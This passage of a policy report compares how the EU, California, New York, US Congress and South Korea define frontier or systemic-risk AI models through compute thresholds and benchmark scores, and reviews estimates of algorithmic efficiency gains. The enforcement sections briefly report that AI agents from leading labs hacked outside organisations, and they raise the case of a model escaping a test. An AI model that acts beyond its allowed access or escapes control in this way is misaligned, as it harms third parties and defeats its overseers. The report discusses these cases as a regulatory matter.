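
The Act calls for indicators and benchmarks to identify high-impact capabilities but does not name any. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggested a method to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but does not represent the Commission's position.

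They begin with a table of models and their scores on several benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark so that all of them have the same average and spread. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. Strong models tend to do well on everything, so the researchers interpret this combination as general capability. In a trial with 33 models and four benchmarks, it accounted for 69% of the variation in scores. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula was:

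Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The regulator picks a reference model on the border of the class, and any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities. For illustration, the researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% of the questions correctly and scored 0.99. They added that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice. Their table omits o1 but includes o1-preview, an early version that OpenAI released four months after GPT-4o. The table below shows what happens to some of the models if o1-preview becomes the reference.

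| Model | Score | In the class if GPT-4o is the reference | In the class if o1-preview is the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.11 | Yes | Yes |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | Yes | Yes |
| o1-mini | 2.53 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large | 0.94 | No | No |

Nine of the 33 models qualify with GPT-4o as the reference, and two qualify with o1-preview. Seven models no longer qualify, although neither they nor the formula has changed.

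Whether the test moves depends on the regulator's choice of reference model, not on the statistics. If the regulator kept GPT-4o as the reference for good, the method would draw a fixed line for general capability, and cheap models would enter the class as they caught up. The regulator would still need new benchmarks as models approached perfect scores on the old ones, but it could run GPT-4o on those too, as long as someone kept a working copy. Hobbhahn and colleagues instead recommend that the regulator update benchmarks and thresholds every six months, and place the line between the weakest model that still counts as most advanced and the strongest one that doesn't. They note that models below a raised threshold may then lose their status. This follows from the Commission's reading of the Act, but it would give ageing models a way out of the class that the guidelines lack, at least for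 those that entered on their benchmark results.

They mostly tested whether the method's ranking of models is stable. Removing any one benchmark changed the ranking little. The rank correlation with the original order, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. Random errors in the benchmark results had similarly small effects unless the errors were large.

Even when the ranking is stable, the classification of models near the threshold can be uncertain. The smallest error the researchers tried had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark. In the formula, an error of that size shifts a model's score by about 0.13, which is more than the 0.05 gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Test conditions can affect scores far more. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored −2.66, near the bottom of the table, because it kept reaching its output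 limit before answering. The researchers flagged this as a known fault in a proof of concept. In a real assessment, the same mistake would have left one of the stronger models of early 2025 outside the systemic-risk class.

Providers might also deliberately get low scores for their models. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, since low scores put off customers. They suggest that if the regulator gets better performance with the same methods, its results should prevail. Reputation may be a weaker deterrent for a company that gives away small models and doesn't depend on topping the rankings.

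To save developers of weak models money, they propose a tiered procedure. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is excluded from further tests, and the next step excludes any model that scores below 40% on GPQA-diamond or 45% on MATH. As a result, nobody checks whether a model with mediocre general knowledge is unusually good at something dangerous. In another study for the Joint Research Centre, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend the most demanding safety tests for models that exceed a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. The second condition would catch some models that a general ranking misses, but only if developers disclose the intended use.

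### The three test cases

The EU test covers old frontier models that are still on sale more reliably than the comparative definitions do. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP stays in the class for as long as it is on the market, unless the Commission has accepted an argument against its classification.

The test has a gap, however, for models released before the rules began. The European Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. If the provider of one of these models first notifies the Commission in the summer of 2027 and argues that the model is not among the most advanced "at the time of notification", it will be compared with the best models of 2027. A model the size of GPT-4, released in 2023, could then lose its systemic-risk classification on the day it received it, although it was among the most advanced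 models at its release.

The Act is weakest in handling cheap new models that only match older ones. If such a model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the Act doesn't presume that it has high-impact capabilities, and the provider doesn't have to notify the Commission. The model's capabilities also fall short of the current leaders', so they don't put it in the systemic-risk class. If its training compute is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission but has a good argument for an exemption.

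Distillation makes it easier to stay below the threshold. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, including answers from a teacher model, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If a student takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on answers from a teacher that took 5 × 10^25, its total is 3 × 10^24 plus the compute used to generate the answers. If the answers are publicly accessible, the compute used to generate them is not counted either. A company that distils its own model may be worse off than a rival that distils the same model, because the Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the original lifecycle and mentions distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary.

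The Commission could still designate the cheap model if it became popular enough. But the number of registered business users is a poor measure of an open-weight model's reach, because people can use it without registering with its developer. The provider of a free and open-source model that isn't classed as having systemic risk needs only a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. It is exempt from giving regulators technical documentation, which might have helped them learn that the model was dangerous.

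The test does not cover the narrow biology model, because it applies only to general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. It gives a chess program, a weather model and a speech transcriber as examples of models that are not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, because they can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model that predicts how proteins fold would most likely be excluded too, unless it could competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

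The reference to biological sequences in *Annex XIII* helps only with models that pass this first test, such as a language model that can also read and write DNA. It may help a good deal with those, because the annex refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality", meaning each kind of input and output. The Commission could then compare such a model with the best models at handling DNA rather than the best models overall, but that threshold would also rise as those models improved.

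### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, order a provider to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

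*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. After OpenAI's agents caused incidents outside the company, a Commission spokesman announced on 11 September that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

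In October the Commission was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The case raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, but the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run.

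As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any decision that designates a model or rules on a provider's claim that its model isn't among the most advanced, so outsiders don't know how strictly it will apply the word "exceptionally". Checking such a claim properly requires testing the model against the current leaders. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. They would have to examine both the newest models, such as those involved in the incidents, and the growing number of larger but unremarkable models whose providers want an exemption.

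## American and Korean laws: fixed numbers and what they let through

American lawmakers have mostly left out the EU's comparison with the leading models and kept only a compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California and New York define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's number. Under a fixed threshold, a model stays covered when a rival releases a better one, but a model trained below the threshold isn't covered even if it can do the same things, however dangerous it is. One of California's early bills contained a clause to deal with this problem.

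### Where the number came from

The figure of 10^26 goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order defined "dual-use foundation models" largely by danger, as broadly trained models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model still met the definition if its developer had added safeguards. The order told the Commerce Department to work out which models companies had to report, and set interim thresholds of 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

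A cheap model that could help with a weapon met the order's definition if it had at least tens of billions of parameters, but its developer had to report it only if it also exceeded one of the interim thresholds. Those thresholds were still in place when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### SB 1047 and the class of 2024

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of "covered models" to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut their models down. The April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", judged by the benchmarks commonly used for leading models.

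Unlike the comparative definitions in the EU and at the Bletchley summit, this clause fixed the comparison at 2024, so the required performance stayed the same however good later models became. Because better methods let developers reach that performance with less compute, the amount of compute that made a model "covered" would have fallen every year. A developer could still work out before training whether a model would be covered by estimating the performance its planned compute would produce with current methods. Fixing the date has a similar effect to keeping GPT-4o as the permanent reference model in Hobbhahn and colleagues' scoring method.

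The clause would have been hard to apply. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used only about a fifth of 10^26 operations, so the 2024 model in the comparison was probably hypothetical when legislators wrote the clause, and developers would have had to guess how well it would perform. The benchmarks measured general performance, so the clause could have missed a model that was mediocre overall but unusually good at hacking. The clause also fits distillation badly, because it was based on the performance expected from a quantity of compute, and much of a distilled model's performance comes from its teacher. A developer could have argued that its own small training run would not have been expected to produce that performance by itself.

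A threshold fixed at the level of 2024 would also have covered more models every year, many of them harmless. The bill addressed this with a "limited duty exemption". A developer qualified if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, and certified this to the state under penalty of perjury. It also qualified if its model was weaker on the relevant benchmarks, and no more capable in general, than a model that already had the exemption. As older capabilities proved safe, developers of weaker models could have certified them as exempt, but a model with a dangerous capability would have stayed covered however far it was behind the leading models.

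The bill also limited arguments based on marginal risk. It defined a hazardous capability as one that enables mass-casualty weapons, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or from crimes a model commits on its own, in a way that would be significantly more difficult "without access to a covered model". The baseline was a world without any covered models, so a developer couldn't defend a dangerous model by pointing to similar ones that already existed, at least if those were covered models too.

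### How the clause disappeared

The clause was still in the bill when the Senate passed it. The California Legislature removed it on 5 June 2024, in the first round of Assembly amendments. The new definition required both more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million at average cloud prices at the time of training. The amended text contains no explanation for the change.

The amendment changed the direction in which the definition would drift. Cloud computing gets cheaper, so $100 million buys more operations each year, and from 2026 the bill would also have raised the dollar amount with inflation. The table below shows the difference, ignoring inflation. It assumes that 10^26 operations cost $70 million in 2024, in line with Heim and Koessler's estimate, and, purely for illustration, that the compute needed for a given performance halves every year and the price of compute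 halves every two years.

| Year of training | Compute needed to be covered under the April text | Compute needed to be covered under the June text |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^26 |

On these assumptions, by 2028 a model would need about 90 times as much compute to be covered by the June text as by the April text. The April text would cover models that caught up with the leaders of 2024, but the June text would leave out those models and some larger and more capable ones.

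The June version did extend the rules to some altered copies. It treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a "derivative" of the original unless the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original compute, and it required the original developer's safety protocol to address the dangers of derivatives. A company that released open weights would therefore have had some responsibility for what others made from them.

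A later version of the California bill would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could perhaps have restored something like the lost clause without a new law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. By then the Assembly had already removed the bill's provision for cheaper models.

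### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their findings as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks.

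The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A company therefore cannot stay under the threshold by training a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations, adding 2 × 10^25 of further training and counting the two separately.

SB 53 leaves open two routes by which capabilities spread. It doesn't mention distillation, and a teacher model's compute is neither part of the student's original training run nor a modification of the student, so apparently only the student's own training compute counts. A company that downloads an open-weight frontier model and strips out its safeguards also apparently doesn't become a "frontier developer", because the term covers only a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The altered model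 may still legally be a frontier model, but no one would be accountable for the alteration.

Most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual gross revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

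A smaller company that trains a frontier model has far fewer duties. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and publish a short description of each new frontier model, including its release date, supported languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to assess whether the model is dangerous. The test is based on a developer's revenue, which may have little to do with how capable its model is. A start-up with plenty of investment but few customers could train one of the world's most capable models and still avoid the main duties.

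Under the law, information that a model outputs doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if the public can get it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website, but not a rival's chatbot. Once a frontier model is in scope, its risks still count under the law even if its capabilities spread to other AI models.

### "Behind the frontier"

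In SB 53's findings, the legislature described a need to track the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. It added that, in the future, models from smaller companies or those "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk", and that additional legislation may then be needed. The legislature thus came close to conceding the argument of the previous sections, but it placed the danger in the future and made the remedy depend on a new law.

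Early drafts of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, amendments to meet opponents' concerns removed that power, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

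Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that only the legislature can adopt the changes. The instructions also direct the department away from the danger described in the findings, because its recommendations are supposed to ensure that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the department follows that literally, it should recommend a higher number as training runs grow, and the definition would stop covering older or cheaper models. The number in SB 53 would then follow the frontier with a delay of a year or more.

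The law also requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition covers them, how simple it is to find out, and whether outsiders can check the answer. These criteria favour compute and revenue over tests of dangerous capabilities. The department must also align the definitions with federal law where this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.

The California Department of Technology has started on its first report, and it took comments on each of the three definitions until 1 June 2026 through its public consultation page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. As of August, the state's register of agency reports listed nothing from the department under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report on how to implement SB 53, lists which companies to cover among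 the early choices that will shape California's management of AI risks for years.

Newsom has asked for stronger rules. In September, after AI agents had hacked outside companies, he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which requested advice on outside auditors inside the laboratories, independent checks on companies' safety documents, a "kill switch" and a wider definition of reportable incidents. None of these concerns which models the law covers. The resulting proposals go further. The governor's office writes in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and could order an emergency shutdown. Taken literally, "all AI companies" would include those whose models fall below 10^26 operations. The legislature would still have to decide how far to go.

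### New York drops distilled models

New York came closer than California to covering capabilities that spread through distillation. Its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered models distilled from these with more than $5 million of compute, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird.

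Even then, the act applied only to "large developers", those that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would not have been covered. The clause mainly covered the small, cheap versions that leading companies make of their own largest models, which was still useful because these versions can have many users.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeals the original text and replaces it with definitions copied almost word for word from California's. It covers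 foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations and doesn't mention distilled models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the test for large developers changed from spending on compute to California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. Summaries written before the amendment can therefore wrongly suggest that the act still covers distillation.

New York's legislators also copied many of California's findings but left out the one about models behind the frontier. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from 2028 a new office in the Department of Financial Services must publish a yearly report that may recommend updates to it. Unlike California's Department of Technology, the office has no instruction to keep the definitions at the frontier, so it could also recommend a lower number or a new clause on distillation.

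### An old model, a cheap match and a biology model

Both state laws still cover an old frontier model if it was big enough. A model that led the field two years ago and used 2 × 10^26 operations remains a frontier model in California whatever its rivals can do, because SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's exit for providers whose models have fallen behind. A large developer's framework must apply to it, and the developer must report incidents. But a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one, so a model released before the law took effect may never have one.

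If the old model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, neither law has ever covered it. GPT-4 is one such model, although it was the best in the world when OpenAI released it.

A cheap new model that matches the old one is out of scope in both states if its cumulative training compute stays below the threshold, whatever it can do and whether or not its weights are open. Even a large developer that is covered because of its other models has to apply its framework only to its frontier models. California encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models, but doesn't require it. SB 1047's April text would probably have covered the cheap model, and the original RAISE Act might have covered it if a large developer had made it by distillation.

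As in the EU, the narrow biology model is out of scope because it isn't general-purpose. Neither state adopted Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models. But a general-purpose model with extra training in biology is covered, like any other, if the developer's total compute exceeds 10^26.

Falling outside these laws currently makes only a modest practical difference, because they mostly require developers to publish and report. Nobody needs California's permission to release a model, covered or not. When a cheaper model matches a covered one but falls outside the law, the public loses a published risk assessment and the developer's duty to tell the state when something goes wrong. Under the governor's proposals, the public could also lose independent testing of such models, unless the new standards in fact apply to everyone.

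### Bills in Congress

The same number has reached Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers foundation models above 10^26 operations, with later fine-tuning included. It then sorts developers by money over the previous 36 months:

| Class of developer | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
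|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer must pass both tests to be in a class. The spending test would catch a well-funded laboratory with modest sales that California's revenue test misses. It would also exempt companies that can reproduce capabilities cheaply, since their low spending makes them less likely to count as large.

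The bill lets an official in the Commerce Department change the thresholds by regulation, but only upwards. That limit is hard to reconcile with the official's duty to set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking gains in algorithmic efficiency into account. If better methods made models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations catastrophically dangerous, the official would need a lower threshold to capture them but would have no power to set one. Every two years the official would have to review whether "an increase is warranted". The European Commission, by contrast, can move the EU's threshold in either direction.

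If Congress passed such a rule, it could influence California, because the state's Department of Technology must consider federal definitions in its yearly recommendations. A higher federal number would be an argument for a higher state number.

The July text also differs from SB 53 on weapons. California counts expert-level help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk, while the federal bill counts "assistance that is not publicly available". The bill keeps California's rule that *information* counts as public only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, but it doesn't repeat that condition for *assistance*. A developer could argue that once a free open-weight model offers the same help, the help is publicly available and its own model no longer poses that risk. On this reading, the spread of a capability to cheap models would also relax the duties on the largest models.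 A court might instead read the two provisions together and reject the argument.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and other members of Congress have proposed two stronger ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. Hashim and colleagues call Trahan's FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three.

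These proposals make the choice of definition more important. In California, a developer whose model falls just below the threshold avoids some paperwork. Under a licensing system, that developer would avoid the only check that could stop the model's release, and so would have a stronger motive to stay below the threshold. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the state definitions would still matter whichever bill passed.

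### South Korea's double condition

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 cumulative training operations. A system above the threshold is covered only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and its risks could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

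In the EU, a model below the compute threshold can still belong to the strictest class if it matches the most advanced models. In South Korea, a system must meet every condition to be covered, so each condition can only narrow the law's scope. A model trained with too little compute is excluded even if it equals the best model in the world. An older frontier model that used enough compute may also be excluded once it is no longer state of the art, unless the authorities judge it by the standards at the time of its release. Meeting the condition about danger would not bring either model into scope.

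## Why the same capability gets cheaper to train

The faster training methods improve, the sooner the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls below a fixed threshold. Published estimates of the rate of improvement range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year, partly because researchers measure different things.

### One improvement, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with a simple model. The performance of an AI model depends on how much money its developer invests in training compute:

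p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars and p is performance on a hard measure, such as the model's loss. The function f_h is hardware price performance, which determines how many operations the money buys, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which determines how well a model performs when trained with that many operations. Together they make up f_c, which Pilz and colleagues call compute investment efficiency. The formula assumes that the developer has enough training data.

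Both f_h and f_a improve over time. A developer can therefore reach a given performance with less money (the access effect) or get a better model for the same money (the performance effect). On a graph of performance against investment, the curve moves up and to the left.

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) had already described the same two effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. They reasoned that better methods work as if every developer had more data. The same data then yields a better model, and less data is enough to match the old performance. They pointed to deepfakes, which would be much less disruptive if they required thousands of hours of video of the victim. One recent system needed only 32 frames.

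Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with three developers whose budgets never change: a large compute investor that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, such as a small AI company, and a compute-limited actor, which is an individual or a small research group. Any model above a certain performance has a new ability, "Capability X", and at first nobody can afford to train one. After the first gain in efficiency, the large investor obtains Capability X, while the other two get better models that still lack it. After further gains, the small company obtains it, and eventually the individual does too. By then the large investor's models are far beyond Capability X.

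As a hypothetical example, suppose Capability X costs $100 million to train today, the large investor has exactly that much, and the cost of any given performance falls fivefold a year. A company with $10 million could train Capability X in about 17 months, and an individual with $10,000 in nearly six years. By the time the company can train Capability X, the large investor's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start.

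### Why the biggest spenders get there first

Everyone in the illustration benefits from the same improvements, but the large investor always finds new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. In reality, its lead is often bigger because leading companies also raise their budgets. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading companies also keep their methods to themselves. OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4.

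Later data support this account. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using each model's training compute, release date and developer to explain its MMLU-Pro benchmark score. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of performance. The training compute of the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, which far outweighed the gains from better methods.

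The lead can still disappear. Some tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, have a ceiling. Software passed 99% accuracy on that task in the early 2000s. Leaders who reach a ceiling can't improve much further, so smaller developers catch up. Leaders can also lose their advantage by releasing a model's weights or having them stolen.

The argument is also weaker for narrow models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in expensive general-purpose models, but they think biological design tools similar to AlphaFold could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. A university laboratory could afford to train such a tool.

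### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers fix a level of performance and record how much training compute is needed to reach it in successive years. Early work used image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Pilz and colleagues cite a 44-fold fall by 2019 in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012. The compute needed to label 93% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. For language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.83-fold a year.

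Newer models are harder to compare with old ones, because most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is a model's training compute, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation Meta used the same recipe at several sizes, so the differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To hold capability constant while b rises by that much, ln(F) has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the training compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold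 a year.

This estimate is very uncertain because k is uncertain. The first two Llama generations imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain, which Ho and colleagues find suspicious. Their full range is from no gain to 50-fold. Their central estimate was about ninefold when they used the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones.

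Other recent estimates are mostly lower. Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last thirds of the period they studied, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the midpoints of those thirds. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Three of those estimates were based on training and one on the compute needed to run models.

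The gain also differs between tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best accuracy achieved with a given amount of compute in the main training run. On four of six tasks, curves fitted to earlier generations of models also described later ones well, which suggests that the same compute gave about the same accuracy across generations. In mathematical reasoning, the accuracy attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising. None of these estimates is specific to a dangerous capability, such as help with a weapon, so they may not hold for one.

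An average may also be the wrong statistic for a regulator, since one unusually efficient developer is enough to bring a capability under a threshold. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro after adjustment for guessing. Over roughly two years, the compute it needed fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Even within one company, some models turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as others.

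### How much of the gain depends on scale

Most estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small language models by changing one component at a time, such as the optimiser, and measuring how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements outside these experiments kept the total under 100-fold at small scale, far below the 22,000-fold estimate.

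Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that the most important improvements save more compute as training runs grow. Around 2017, language models began to move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, which today's models use. In the experiments, a Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only about a twenty-ninth to reach a stricter one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that this change alone reduced the compute needed 352-fold. All the improvements together reduced it about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For a tiny training run of 10^16 FLOP, the reduction over the whole period may be only 20-fold.

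This is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data, and they covered methods only up to 2023. These limits probably explain why Mertens and colleagues found such large gains among small models. They looked at the test scores of finished models, which also reflect better data, additional training and help from teacher models, all of which small developers can use.

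Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large models that appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary Transformers. A dangerous capability that first appears in 2026 will appear in a model that already uses modern methods, so the savings from abandoning LSTMs are a poor guide to how soon a cheaper model will have the same capability.

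*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show that the measured gain in training efficiency depends on the scale of the comparison. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, the company reports a gain of about threefold. But if it applies the 2026 methods to a training run of only 10^25 FLOP, and the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, the gain is only 2.5-fold. Davidson wants to know whether AI research could accelerate itself while compute stays fixed, but the smaller-scale comparison also suits a compute threshold better. The developer of a cheaper model is matching a capability that somebody has already reached, so the relevant gain is the compute saved at that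 level.

If reductions in training compute are smaller for smaller training runs, the compute needed to reach a given capability could quickly fall below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and still take many years to come within reach of an individual.

### Training compute, training cost and the cost of use

Cheaper chips bring a capability within reach of more developers, but they don't help a model escape a compute threshold, which is set in operations, not dollars. According to Pilz and colleagues, the price performance of the chips used for machine learning rose about 1.4-fold a year between 2006 and 2021, doubling about every two years. Combined with the 2.5-fold yearly gain in image classification algorithms, this means the cost of training a classifier should fall about 3.5-fold a year. The actual cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell about 3.8-fold a year, from over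 $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Some widely quoted growth rates also include spending. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines better hardware, larger investments and more efficient algorithms into growth of about tenfold a year in "effective compute". That rate describes how fast the leading developers' resources are growing, so using it to predict when a capability will fall below a threshold would give far too early a date.

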